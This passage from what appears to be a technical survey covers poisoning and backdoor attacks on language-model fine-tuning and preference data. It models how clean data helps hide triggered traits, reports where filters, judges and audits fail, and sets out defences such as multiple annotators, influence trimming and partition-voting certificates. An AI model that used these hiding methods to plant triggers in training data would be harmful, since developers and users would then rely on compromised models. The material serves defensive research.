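$$n_p\,(\theta - b_1 - b_2)^2 \;+\; a\,b_1^2 \;+\; c\,b_2^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the penalties for attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The task shapes the whole prompt, while a single name is a minor detail, so a small adjustment tied to the task is enough to change the answer. At the minimum, $a\,b_1 = c\,b_2$, so the trait is attributed almost entirely to the task.

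This makes the poison look harmless, because a trait tied to continuing lists of numbers doesn't appear when a tester asks everyday questions.

Each clean example adds a penalty for crediting the task, because the task is present and the trait isn't. With $n_c$ clean examples, $a$ becomes $a + q\,n_c$, where $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task. Solving for $b_2$ gives the fraction $L$ of the trait that the model ties to the trigger:

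$$L = \frac{b_2}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

The next table applies this formula with the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$.

| Poisoned | Clean | Similarity $q$ | Trait tied to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
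| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

In the experiments, adding more poisoned demonstrations makes no difference without clean data, and adding clean data from an unrelated task doesn't help either. When clean data from a similar task is added, the poison's effect rises quickly at first, then levels off at a ceiling that depends on the amount of poison.

Measurements inside two of the models also fit the account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved each model's internal state in the direction that an instruction to speak German would push it. In the model trained only on poison, the shift was small and appeared with every name, at 100 units for the trigger name and 51 for others. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for the trigger name and close to zero for others.

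The digit experiment shows the same change in behavior. The researchers added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. When the network trained on these images without clean versions, it called 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 a 7 even when there was no patch, because it had linked the label to the kind of digit. When the researchers added clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the network no longer made this link and responded to the patch instead, including on digits they had never poisoned.

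On this account, the refusals in Souly and colleagues' sets may have helped the backdoor stay hidden, or even helped it form. Refusals of harmful requests without the trigger are clean data of the same kind as the poison. They teach the model to refuse in general, but they also teach it to link compliance with the trigger rather than with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't vary the number of refusals independently, so we can't tell from their results whether the refusals had either effect.

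### Results that don't fit

The statistical model doesn't account for several findings. It predicts that no amount of poison works alone, yet Gemma-3-4b answered the trigger name in German up to 26% of the time after training on 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, and 100% of the time after 200,000. Clean data was necessary only for intermediate doses of poison. The statistical model also leaves out batches and the choice of training algorithm, both of which affected the results. Gemma never learned to answer in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive algorithm.

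The formula also predicts the peaks in the wrong place. For a fixed total number of examples, it puts the strongest effect at a poisoned share of $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is 50% when the clean and poisoned examples share the same task. The effect peaked at 30% to 35% for the number lists, and the strongest results for bird names in Gemma came at 8% and 15%. Clean data therefore helped the attacker more, relative to poison, than the formula implies. Clarke and colleagues call the model behind the formula a simplified hypothesis.

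Some poisoned examples work without clean data. When they trained Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice alone, it became misaligned on every kind of prompt. They then added a trigger to the bad examples and mixed in 30,000 ordinary ones. Misalignment persisted on prompts with the trigger, at around 40% for one trigger and 50% for another, but on other prompts it fell to its level before fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues had seen the same narrowing with recipes and code. Clean data helps an attacker with blatant examples hide the attack, while an attacker with subtle examples may need it for the attack to work at all. A reviewer who judges the examples without the rest of the set could therefore miss the danger.

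Apart from the digit classifier, all of this evidence comes from two small language models, and nearly all of it from LoRA. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the backdoor formed in all nine runs but later vanished in six. They haven't tested larger models with full training, and they built all the poisoned sets themselves.

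## Checking and filtering the examples

A developer who specifies a model's values with a few examples can read every one before using them. The table shows how long this takes if a reader spends three minutes on each preference pair and works 2,000 hours a year. Three minutes is an assumption, and pairs with long answers would take longer.

| Pairs | One reader | Two independent readers |
|---|---|---|
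| 20 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 2,000 | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| 200,000 | 10,000 hours (5 years) | 20,000 hours (10 years) |

A developer with 200,000 pairs could read a random sample, but it might not contain any poisoned pairs. If 100 of the pairs are poisoned, a sample of 2,000 contains one of them on average and none 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). The developer would also have to recognize any poisoned pair in the sample as sabotage.

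Wu and colleagues argue that manual screening can't reliably find flipped labels, because a label that looks wrong may just reflect an unusual preference. This is a serious problem for a dataset that pools many strangers' opinions. It matters less when the set is supposed to express one developer's policy or one user's tastes, since that person can check each label against their own view. But even a careful reader could miss a trigger made of ordinary words, especially if all the labels are correct, as they were in Zhao and colleagues' poisoned prompts.

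### Second labels and records of origin

Having two people label each pair makes a dishonest annotator much easier to catch. If four of PKU-SafeRLHF's 70 annotators were dishonest and one randomly chosen annotator labelled each pair, the four would supply the only label for nearly 6% of pairs. With two randomly chosen annotators per pair, they would supply both labels for only 0.25%. On most other pairs that a dishonest annotator mislabelled, the two labels would conflict, and a supervisor could review the pair.

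Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators and taking a majority vote among many labels for each query. With three random annotators per pair, the four dishonest ones would hold a majority on 0.7% of pairs. They would also decide other pairs, because honest annotators often disagree and a single dishonest vote would then break the tie. Extra labels are expensive for a large dataset but cost almost nothing for a set of 20.

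Developers can also record who wrote each prompt and answer and who labelled each pair. If one example turns out to be poisoned, they can recheck everything else from the same person. A cryptographic signature on the reviewed file will show whether anyone has changed it since, but it won't reveal poison that the reviewers missed.

The prompts need protection as much as the labels do. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking whether anyone altered the prompts while preferences were being collected, because their attacks needed far more poisoned data when the prompts contained no trigger. If the developer writes the prompts and keeps a signed copy, an annotator can't add a trigger to them.

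### Outliers and high losses

For larger sets, developers can use automatic filters. Most of these compare each example with the rest of the set, so they have little to compare against when there are only five examples.

Outlier detection removes the examples that differ most from the others. In one version, called spectral signatures, a trained network turns each example into a list of numbers, $h_i$, in its last layer. The developer finds the direction $v$ along which these lists vary most and gives each example the score

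$$\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average list. In image classifiers, the last layers amplify the trigger, so poisoned images tend to get the highest scores. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in a language model, even with 5% of the pairs poisoned and a working backdoor. They also grouped the pairs by their effect on the gradient of the last layer. The groups that consisted mostly of poison contained only one to five pairs each, out of more than 2,000 poisoned pairs in the set.

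Another common filter is to train a model once, remove the examples with the highest loss, and train again. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 95%, a correctly labeled pair has a loss of 0.05, and the same pair with its label flipped has a loss of 3.0. But this works only while the model still gives the poisoned labels a low probability. A trigger lets the model fit the poisoned pairs without changing its predictions on other pairs, and the loss on the poisoned pairs then falls.

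Pathmanathan and colleagues tested filtering by loss on a Mistral model trained with 5% poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison in all three attacks they tested. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss eliminated 60% of the poison in the attack that selected pairs by their DPO score, but did poorly against the other two. It would still have left about 850 poisoned pairs in the DPO-score attack, four times the 212 selected pairs that were enough to make Llama 2 harmful in an earlier test. If the low-loss filter also removed a tenth of the set, about 70% of the pairs it discarded were clean.

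Wu and colleagues tested filters against label flips without a trigger. Their high-loss filter removed one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker had flipped, so at least a third of the discarded pairs were honest. They also tried spectral signatures and ALIBI, which adds random noise to the labels to limit each one's influence and then corrects for the noise statistically. On the chatbot safety data, with only 0.3% of the labels flipped, the attack remained almost 100% successful against all three. The repetition in that dataset may explain why the high-loss filter failed. If the attacker flips most of the labels for one answer, the model learns the flipped labels, and the remaining honest ones look like errors.

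ALIBI did better on other tasks. On product reviews with 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting an item and about 40% for demoting one. It also helped on two of the three simulated robots. These reductions are meaningful, but the attacker still has a good chance of success.

### Word counts and AI judges

Simpler filters can catch cruder attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on poisoned fine-tuning sets from earlier research. The first removes examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect set compared with a reference set. The second asks a language model to judge the examples. In the basic version, the model reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes and removes the examples that match. In the last two rows of the table, the defender already knew exactly how the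 attack worked.

| Poisoned set | Poison caught by word counts | Poison caught by AI judge | Clean examples removed (counts, judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger phrase | 100% | 100% | 0%, 6% |
| Facts that together suggest a dictator's persona | 100% | 100% | 0%, 0.07% |
| Examples about one country's food | 0% | 100% | 0%, 0% |

Word counts might also expose some attacks on preference data that their designers consider hard to detect. Baumgärtner and colleagues call detection ineffective against their attack, but they based this on similarity measures and did not run a filter. Their figures show that, across each dataset as a whole, word use differed more between poisoned and preferred answers than between preferred and rejected answers. The divergence was 0.32 compared with 0.11 on the Reddit data, and 0.27 compared with 0.15 on HH-RLHF.

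The repeated name is an even clearer sign. According to Fu and colleagues, the preferred answers in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs originally mentioned Tesla 56 times. Their attack added the name to about 4,800 more answers. A developer with an older copy of the dataset could find that increase by comparing word counts. This check wouldn't work against an attacker who wanted to make a model less cautious or more flattering, because there would be no such name to count.

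### Scoring pairs with a trusted model

A developer who already has a trusted reward model can use it to score both answers in each pair and flag the pairs where the label disagrees with the scores. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not try this, but the accuracy of their clean reward models indicates how well it might have worked. This table covers the most common type of poisoned pair in their attack, in which an answer containing the mention the attacker wants is labeled better than an answer that people had rejected.

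| Dataset | Honest pairs flagged | Poisoned pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 28% | 42% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 27% | 20% |

On the second dataset, the check would have been more likely to remove honest pairs than poisoned ones. The poisoned answers were rewritten versions of answers that people had liked, so many were better than the rejected answers. A general reward model would also be a poor check on a small personal set, because it would flag the user's unusual preferences, which are the reason for collecting the set.

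The clean reward model was more useful for choosing among a poisoned chatbot's outputs. It seldom chose an answer with the mention the attacker wanted until most of the chatbot's answers contained it. Baumgärtner and colleagues only simulated this defense and did not retrain the chatbot on the clean model's choices. They recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

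Filtering for quality produced the largest improvement in the tests on preference data. Fu and colleagues used Superfilter to keep only the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs that scored best for instruction following. The trigger's damage to helpfulness fell from 48.0 to 8.4 points in Llama-3-8B and from 50.2 to 6.4 in Qwen-1.5-14B, and answers to ordinary prompts showed almost no change. However, this filtering discards about 55,800 of the 61,966 pairs, nearly all of them clean.

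The filter's choice of pairs may only partly explain why the attack weakened. A random tenth of the set would have contained about 310 poisoned pairs instead of 3,098, and that reduction alone might have weakened the attack. Fu and colleagues did not compare the filter with random selection or report how many poisoned pairs the filter kept.

### Measuring each pair's influence

An influence filter removes the examples that could do the most damage, whether or not they look suspicious. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* develops this approach for DPO. For a language model with fixed features, it scores pair $i$ by how far a flip would shift the training gradient:

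$$s_i=\beta\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features. This score is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label, so the developer can calculate it from the poisoned set. A method called Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the high-scoring ones less weight.

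The researchers prove a limit on how far the training gradient can be from the one that the full, clean dataset would give. For a set of $N$ pairs, it is

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}\;+\;\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. The first term allows for the clean information lost by removing pairs, and the second for flips among the pairs that remain. The limit holds for any choice of up to $K$ flips, so it covers a deliberate attacker.

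Suppose 10 pairs in a set of 1,000 have a score of 1, the rest have a score of 0.1, and the attacker can flip 10 labels. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the gradient by up to 0.010. After trimming, the surviving flips can shift it by about 0.001, but losing the information in the trimmed pairs could shift it by up to another 0.011. The total limit is about 0.012, slightly worse than with no defence. This is true in general, because the sum in the first term, divided by $N$, equals the limit on the attacker's shift without trimming.

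In the paper's experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-scoring pairs. Removing one pair from a set of five discards a fifth of the developer's examples, though much less information may be lost if that pair resembles the rest. The analysis covers only flipped labels, and most of the experiments used simplified models.

Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal activity. *SAFER* (2025) describes a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to separate this activity into distinct features, then uses those features to identify preference labels that are problematic or have an unusually large effect.

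### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Instead of removing bad labels, a developer can change the loss to allow for them. rDPO, which Fu and colleagues included in their comparison of training methods, assumes that each label has the same small probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong. If $\ell$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\ell'$ is the loss with the label reversed, rDPO uses

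$$\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell-\epsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\epsilon}$$

When errors are random, this correction works exactly on average. Let $\ell_c$ be the loss for the correct label and $\ell_f$ the loss for the false one. The pair has the correct label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the false one with probability $\epsilon$, so the average is

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{(1-\epsilon)\ell_c-\epsilon\,\ell_f}{1-2\epsilon}+\epsilon\,\frac{(1-\epsilon)\ell_f-\epsilon\,\ell_c}{1-2\epsilon}=\ell_c$$

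The false label's contribution cancels, leaving the loss that clean data would have given.

The errors in a trigger attack aren't random, so they don't cancel out. Suppose rDPO's assumed error rate, $\epsilon$, is 5% and the model doesn't yet prefer either answer in a poisoned pair. The pair then pulls the model towards the false label 11% harder under rDPO than under ordinary DPO. Correctly labelled pairs also pull 11% harder, so the balance between the two kinds of pair stays the same. This fits the tests by Fu and colleagues, in which rDPO had only a very small advantage over DPO.

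*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* notes that earlier work on robust preference training mainly assumes random errors, or differences between the training data and real use, instead of deliberately flipped labels. A noise-tolerant loss is reasonable protection against tired annotators' mistakes, but there is little evidence that it protects against deliberate sabotage. A filter that performs well in tests may still fail against a new attack, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its stated limit.

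### Examples that look harmless

Examples that look harmless individually can still teach a model a trait together. For instance, lists of numbers taught Clarke and colleagues' models to answer in German. Draganov and colleagues report a 2026 attack of this general kind that survived eleven data-level defences, including judges given an exact description of how it worked.

In most of the tests behind that result, every example was poisoned. The attack was weaker when a smaller share was poisoned, so adding clean data from another source should weaken it. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could notice a pattern. They also used thousands of machine-written examples, so the danger is greatest for a developer who downloads or generates a large set. A developer who writes ten demonstrations by hand avoids this risk because no one else supplies the examples.

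### Auditing the trained model

Poison can get past every check on the data, so developers also need to test the model after training. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models they had poisoned to favor a particular person or institution. The first used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation. In the second, the auditor writes the opening words of an answer and lets the model continue. In the third, the auditor asks the model about its favorite things. GPT-5 judged whether the responses in the second and third audits seemed odd.

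Direct questions worked best. They flagged 100% of the evaluations of poisoned models and 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Petri's scores barely differed between poisoned and clean models, and the second audit gave mixed results.

A 30% false-alarm rate is a serious drawback when poisoning is rare. If 5 models in 100 were poisoned and these rates applied to whole models, the audit would flag all 5, along with about 28 clean ones. A developer can reduce false alarms by asking the same questions before and after training and looking for changes. Draganov and colleagues also suggest comparing the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning.

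Both direct questions and supplied openings did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to come across it or something similar. Fu and colleagues found that similar phrases can still have some effect. In Llama-3-8B, their exact trigger lowered helpfulness by 48 points, and six paraphrases lowered it by 2 to 19 points. Varied everyday prompts might therefore reveal a weak form of some backdoors, though a two-point drop would be easy to overlook.

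Screening the model's answers can't replace an audit if the screen doesn't detect the kind of harm the poisoning causes. Fu and colleagues added Llama Guard, a model that blocks unsafe responses, to their poisoned Llama-3-8B, but the trigger still lowered helpfulness by 47.5 points. An answer can be unhelpful or dishonest without being unsafe, and Llama Guard isn't designed to block such answers.

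Removing the backdoor is much easier once a developer has found the trigger. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, poisoned Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump in 7,397 of 8,552 answers to prompts with the trigger. Fine-tuning the model on examples that paired the trigger with normal answers cut this to 18, compared with 36 for a model that was never poisoned. Training the model to avoid the poisoned answers cut the count to zero, but the developer has to identify the poisoned examples first.

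## Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data

Filters may miss some poisoned examples. A developer can instead limit any one example's influence by splitting the training set into separate parts, training one model on each, and using the answer that most of the models give. Because a poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part, the developer can prove that a given output wouldn't change if up to a stated number of training examples were poisoned. Such a proof is called a certificate.

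Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced this defence for image classifiers.

### Counting the votes

Suppose 16 of 20 models vote for one answer and 4 vote for another, a lead of 12. Each model that an attacker controls can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Five changed votes leave the winner ahead 11 to 9. A sixth ties the vote at 10 to 10, and the outcome then depends on how the developer breaks ties. In general, $k$ changed votes can't overturn a lead of more than $2k$.

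The tie-breaking rule has to be fixed in advance. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and give a tie to the lower number. If answer $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of changes it is certain to survive is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival answer has the lower number and would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The floor brackets mean rounding down. A vote of 16 to 4 therefore survives six changes if the winner has the lower number and five if it doesn't.

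This calculation assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. The developer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned, or whether any are. If the winning answer leads by 12 votes and no more than five models were trained on poisoned examples, a clean set would have produced the same answer.

The guarantee depends on how the developer divides the set. If each part were a block of consecutive examples, inserting one example at the start would push others across every boundary and change every part. Levine and Feizi avoid this by assigning each example to a part based on its own content. They also fix the training order and random seeds, so the same part always produces the same model.

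A rewritten example counts as two changes, one removal and one insertion, because its new content may put it in a different part. A vote that tolerates five changes can therefore withstand five added examples but only two rewritten ones. If the developer ignores labels when assigning examples to parts, each flipped label affects only one part.

Splitting the data into more parts raises the maximum guarantee, which is about half the number of parts, but leaves less data for each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on two image datasets. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

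| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object (50,000 images) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

On the harder task, splitting the data into more parts weakened the guarantee because the models became too inaccurate to agree. Levine and Feizi got much better results when the attacker could only flip labels, because every model could then learn from all the images without their labels and needed its own part only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photographs was 89% and the median guarantee covered 392 flips.

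Language models have a similar advantage, since they have already learned from a great deal of text before fine-tuning. But the voting models usually share that earlier training. If the base model contains a backdoor, all of them may inherit it, and a certificate for the fine-tuning data doesn't cover an inherited backdoor.

### Certifying text

An image classifier chooses one answer from a short list, whereas a language model generates a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on those before it, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote one token at a time. Each model predicts the next token from the prompt and the answer so far, the token with the most votes is added to the answer, and the models vote again.

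They certify two properties. Stability means that poison can't change the output at all. Validity means that poison can't produce an output from a list the developer has marked as harmful. Validity often matters more for safety, since changing the first word of kitchen-cleaning advice from "You" to "To" makes little difference, while adding a suggestion to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous.

Validity is also easier to guarantee than stability. Suppose 10 of 20 models choose token A, 6 choose B, 4 choose C and none choose D, which is harmful. Two changed votes can tie A and B, so stability is guaranteed against only one. D has to overtake both A and B to win. Five changed votes give D five, but A or B still has at least six. A sixth lets D win with six votes, against five each for A and B and four for C. Validity is therefore guaranteed against five changed votes.

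Ghitu and Wicker split HH-RLHF into 20 parts and used DPO to align 20 copies of each of three small open models. If they used all 160,800 pairs, each part held about 8,000. For different numbers of poisoned examples, the table shows the percentage of test prompts for which the guarantee covered the first token of the answer.

| Model and guarantee | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, stability, simple vote | 94.6 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
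| OLMo-1B, stability, run-off | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| OLMo-1B, validity | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | 82.6 | 54.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, stability, simple vote | 86.3 | 66.2 | 45.2 | 26.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma2-2B, stability, run-off | 100 | 98.9 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Gemma2-2B, validity | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 65.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, stability, simple vote | 91.8 | 79.7 | 67.4 | 50.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, stability, run-off | 100 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 53.9 |
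| Qwen1.5-4B, validity | 100 | 99.0 | 95.6 | 72.6 | 38.6 |

*Run-Off Election* (2023) introduced the run-off, a second vote in which every model chooses between the top two answers from the first. Models that first voted for other answers must now choose one of these two, which usually widens the winner's lead.

Twenty models can tolerate at most about nine poisoned examples, because ten changed votes would turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. Nine examples are less than 0.006% of the 160,800. The certificate is this small because it treats a whole part of 8,000 pairs as lost once one pair is poisoned, although one pair in 8,000 would rarely have much effect.

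The first token of an answer often determines whether the answer is a refusal, but most of a model's values show up over whole sentences.

### Longer answers

The guarantee for a passage is only as strong as that for its most closely contested token. If each token independently had a 95% chance of being certifiable, a run of ten would have a 60% chance and a run of 100 about 0.6%. The next table shows how many tokens the guarantee covered on average. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker took an unsafe answer from the dataset and measured how far into it the models could get before poison could make them choose its next token.

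| Model and guarantee | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, stability, run-off | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, stability, run-off | 8.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, stability, run-off | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| OLMo-1B, validity | 20.8 | 19.7 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma2-2B, validity | 20.5 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 13.1 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, validity | 25.4 | 23.9 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 8.6 |

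Stability lasts for only about eight tokens, less than a typical sentence, even against a single poisoned example. Validity lasts longer, but it rules out only the specific unsafe answer the researchers specified. Poison might still lead the models to give the same harmful advice in different words.

Ghitu and Wicker report much higher validity when they certify 100 prompts together. An attacker must use the same poisoned examples against all the prompts, and the examples that best change one answer may not change another. With nine poisoned examples, this collective certificate covered the first token on 93% to 99% of prompts and extended to more than 21 tokens. It guarantees that a certain share of the prompts are safe but doesn't identify which ones, so it offers less protection against an attacker who cares about a single question.

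The collective figures also warrant caution because the published formula doesn't match the accompanying proof. The formula prevents the attacker from using any model that doesn't already vote for the harmful token, whereas the proof excludes only the models that do. This may be a misprint, but if the software had the same error, the results would be far too favorable.

### Computing costs and quality

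Training 20 models, each on a twentieth of the data, takes about as much compute as training one model on all of it. Ghitu and Wicker trained each of their models for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for a single model. Answering takes more compute, because all 20 models must process every token.

The slowdown was much greater in a second experiment, which used 500 parts of 100 examples each to teach models to call the right software tool. On one graphics processor, the time per answer rose from 0.3 seconds to 150. Running all the models at once on separate hardware would bring it back to 0.3 seconds, but the developer would have to pay for that hardware. To turn the median answer into a different valid tool call, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples.

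The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, so 100 examples were enough for each model to learn something useful. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples. Ghitu and Wicker give no figure for a single model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

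Voting on five tokens at a time cuts the computation needed to check validity to about a fifth, with similar guarantees. When Ghitu and Wicker tried this on HH-RLHF, later parts of the answers were more robust than earlier ones. The models had begun to converge on stock phrases and refusals, which they attribute partly to the small size of each model's share of the data. High agreement can therefore be a sign of bland answers as well as of well-learned values.

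### A test against an actual attack

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the 20 models against Fu and colleagues' attack, which plants mentions of a company or political subject. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded less often against the vote than against a single model in all 24 comparisons. For mentions of Tesla in OLMo-1B, the success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%, the highest against any voting group.

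The certificate can't explain this result. Poisoning 10% of the pairs puts roughly 800 poisoned pairs in every part, so there were no clean models to outvote the others. But each model trained on a twentieth as many poisoned pairs as the single model, for a twentieth as many steps, and either difference could have weakened the backdoor. Ghitu and Wicker don't report how any of the 20 models performed alone, so the vote may have contributed little.

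### Splitting by contributor

An attacker who supplies many examples can reach every part if the developer divides the set by content. Four dishonest PKU-SafeRLHF annotators could label nearly 19,000 pairs, enough to affect all 20 parts. If the developer puts each annotator's work in a single part, those four people can affect at most four models, however many labels they flip, so any lead of more than eight votes is safe. Dividing the set by annotator requires a reliable record of who labelled what, and an attacker with several accounts could still reach several parts.

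Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, also treat each data source as a unit, because they assume an adversarial supplier may corrupt everything it provides. They train one model on each supplier's dataset. For each possible next token, they take the lowest probability that any of these models assigns, then rescale the results to add up to one. If one model assigns a token a probability of 90% and another assigns it 1%, they use 1% before rescaling. The combined output is therefore unlikely to show a habit that only one dataset teaches.

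The combined models write new answers to the training prompts, and the researchers fine-tune a fresh model on those answers. Only this last model has to run after training, which removes the main drawback of voting. In their experiments, the method suppressed unwanted behavior from deliberate poisoning and from subliminal learning, while keeping the skill that the datasets had in common.

This approach doesn't provide the same kind of certificate. The final model would be provably unaffected only if poison could not have changed any of the text it trained on, and token-by-token guarantees seldom cover that much text. The approach also needs more datasets that teach the wanted behavior than teach any one unwanted behavior.

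### Ten demonstrations in five parts

In principle, voting can withstand poisoning of a large share of a very small set. If a developer splits ten demonstrations into five pairs, trains a model on each pair, and all five models agree, poisoning two demonstrations can't change the majority answer. Those two are 20% of the set, a far larger share than any certificate for HH-RLHF covers. The developer can also assign each of the ten positions in the set to a pair in advance, so that rewriting a demonstration affects only one model.

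| Parts | Demonstrations in each | Poison tolerated if all agree | Poison tolerated if one disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

It is hard to get the models to agree on the right answer after so little training. The next table shows how often a vote among five models is right, and how often it is right by a large enough margin to withstand poisoning, assuming that the models choose between two answers and make their mistakes independently.

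| Each model right | Vote right | Right and safe from one poisoned demonstration | Right and safe from two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 53% | 17% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 59% |

Five models that are each right 70% of the time can vote reasonably well together, but their vote would be both correct and guaranteed against two poisoned demonstrations only about one time in six. Levine and Feizi could use models that were right half the time because they had 3,000 of them and ten possible answers, so the wrong votes were split among nine answers.

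Whether two demonstrations are enough depends on the value. DITTO learned much of a person's writing style from one to three texts. A style evident in every text could probably survive the split, but a rule with exceptions might not. If only one of the ten demonstrations shows when the model should refuse, four of the five models are trained without it, and the vote removes the exception just as it would remove poison.

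*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense when it uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples. That would favor large pretrained models, which can learn from very few examples. But a constant factor can matter a lot when the defense can tolerate only one or two poisoned demonstrations.

No published test appears to have split ten demonstrations of a value among separately trained models. The closest evidence is the tool-calling experiment, where each model had 100 examples.

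### Separate prompts that vote

Voting is easier with few-shot prompts because they require no training. The developer puts different demonstrations in separate prompts, sends the same query with each, and counts the answers. A poisoned demonstration can influence only the prompt that contains it, so the same calculation applies.

The nearest direct test comes from research on privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) limited how much any one demonstration could affect the answer, to stop a model from revealing the demonstrations in its prompt. They used ten prompts with four demonstrations each and added random noise to the vote counts. They also ran the vote without noise, which is the version shown here. All figures are percentages of correct answers from a small version of GPT-3.

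| Task | No demonstrations | One prompt | Ten prompts voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.6 | 91.9 | 92.9 |
| Product reviews | 93.8 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| News topics | 52.6 | 68.8 | 82.2 |
| Types of question | 23.0 | 27.0 | 26.3 |

Voting therefore barely reduced accuracy, and it helped considerably on news topics, where single prompts gave very uneven results. But the ten prompts had about 40 demonstrations in total and the single prompt had four, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer divides a fixed set of ten demonstrations.

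The experiment didn't include poisoned demonstrations or report the margins of victory, so it can't show how many poisoned demonstrations the vote would have tolerated. A test could use the design of *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), which corrupts one of four demonstrations, trying each position in turn, on tasks that models can't do without demonstrations. Voting would not have stopped the heaviest attacks on few-shot prompts, because Zhao and colleagues poisoned up to six demonstrations in a prompt, and a vote among ten single-demonstration prompts can withstand four at most.

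Whole answers are harder to combine than labels because two prompts rarely produce identical text. Wu, Panda and colleagues collected the words that appeared most often across 100 answers and asked the model to write a new answer using them. On questions about documents, this method scored 62.4 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 50.7 for a single prompt. On summaries of conversations, its best version scored 42.4, slightly below the 43.3 for a single prompt.

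A grader avoids this problem because it produces a number. A developer with five graded examples could put each in its own prompt and take the median of the five grades. If two of the examples were poisoned, the median would still fall within the range of the other three grades. However, Ye and Benton's graders were easy to exploit even with all five examples in one prompt, and a grader with only one would probably be even easier to exploit.

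## How the cost of an attack changes with the size of the set

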